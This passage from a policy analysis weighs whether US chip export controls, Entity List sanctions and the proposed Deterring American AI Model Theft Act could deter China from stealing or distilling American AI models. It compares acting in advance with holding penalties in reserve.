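Events since November 2026 have pushed q up. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. BIS did not mention stolen models when it announced the rule. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, says the scrutiny of Nvidia has made further restrictions more likely both at the White House and in Congress (*Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*, EconoTimes, 2026). A Chinese official reading this news would conclude that tighter controls are coming whether or not China steals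 anything.

White House adviser Kevin Hassett did make a conditional threat on 29 November, but it was about smuggling. He said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Smugglers have almost certainly brought such chips in already, so China can't avoid that penalty by behaving better from now on.

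Even in the more favourable example, the loss of compute would be a weak deterrent. At the baseline growth rate, China would make up the shortfall of 180,000 H100e in two months. A stolen model would put it four to eight months ahead of any model it could download. Compute and model quality aren't directly comparable, but a state that values the model highly would probably accept the loss of compute to get it.

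### Proposals to punish model theft

The closest thing to a link between chip controls and copied models is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it unanimously in April, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), and its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. It works in stages:

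1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models.
2. It would publish the attackers' names.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List.
4. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) fits the theft of weights badly. Its opening statement of purpose mentions model weights, but its definition of an attack refers to "querying" a model, which is how distillation is done. Hacking into a developer's servers and copying the weight files would not clearly meet that definition.

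The timing in the June version is also odd. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) limits the Entity List vote to attacks after the first assessment. If Commerce used its full 180 days, the vote would cover only 30 days of conduct. Still, punishing future attacks is a better deterrent than punishing past ones, because companies can still avoid the penalty.

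A listing would add little to chip denial, because sellers already need licences to send advanced chips to any Chinese company. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu is on the list, yet a US standards agency has called the company's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

Supporters nevertheless connect the two policies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls because it spares Chinese companies from training their own models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, promised in a single sentence to modernise export controls and restrict distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation when it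 called for tighter export controls in July. The White House was vaguer in its April memorandum on distillation, promising only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these proposals makes a particular chip control depend on whether a state steals weights.

Washington's record also keeps p low. By mid-October it had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the US government nearly listed DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the two presidents. Beijing has good reason to think that fear of Chinese retaliation would hold Washington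 back again.

### Acting beforehand or holding measures in reserve

The main argument for acting before a theft is that controls on memory, servicing and new tools would otherwise take effect only after the stolen model had lost its lead. Early controls also work when nobody discovers the theft or proves who did it, whereas a threat would not deter a state that expects to escape notice. A public threat to restrict memory or tools also gives Chinese companies a reason to stockpile them, as they did before the HBM rule of December 2024.

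Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for holding penalties in reserve, although it discusses sanctions over distillation, not chip controls. It argues that a president has leverage when he or she can delay a penalty, attach conditions to it or trade it away, and that a mandatory penalty would remove all three options. With that discretion, a president could spare Chinese laboratories that stopped distilling. But the same discretion lets a president do nothing. A mandatory penalty would leave less room for bargaining but would raise p.

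A simple comparison helps. Assume that the harm from a stolen model falls in proportion to the compute the thief loses†. Acting beforehand then reduces the expected harm by r, the share of compute denied at the time of the theft. Holding the measures back reduces it by d, the proportion by which the threat lowers the chance of theft. Ignoring any denial after the theft, holding back is better if

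d > r.

With r at 10 per cent, the central figure for the third year, a threat would have to cut a 30 per cent chance of theft to below 27 per cent, which is a small reduction. For hacking, where r is practically zero, any deterrent effect would favour holding back. But the expected penalty is worth at most two months of growth, and much less if Beijing expects tighter controls anyway, so d could easily be close to zero as well, and nobody has measured it. The comparison also leaves out other reasons for tightening controls, such as slowing China's training of its own models.

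Controls on memory and chipmaking tools are poor threats because they act slowly and buyers can prepare for them, so governments that want these controls should adopt them early. Cutting off rented compute is a better threat because BIS could revoke a licence within days, and a customer can't store unused hours.

The November rule has made this threat smaller but easier to carry out. Before the rule, China could have lost access to about a million H100e abroad. Now BIS directly controls the compute it licenses, perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 H100e including exempt recommender systems. It could rebuild the threat by issuing more licences, on the understanding that it would revoke them after a theft. But if it licensed another 400,000 H100e for that purpose, Chinese companies could use them to train and run models until Washington decided that China had stolen a model.
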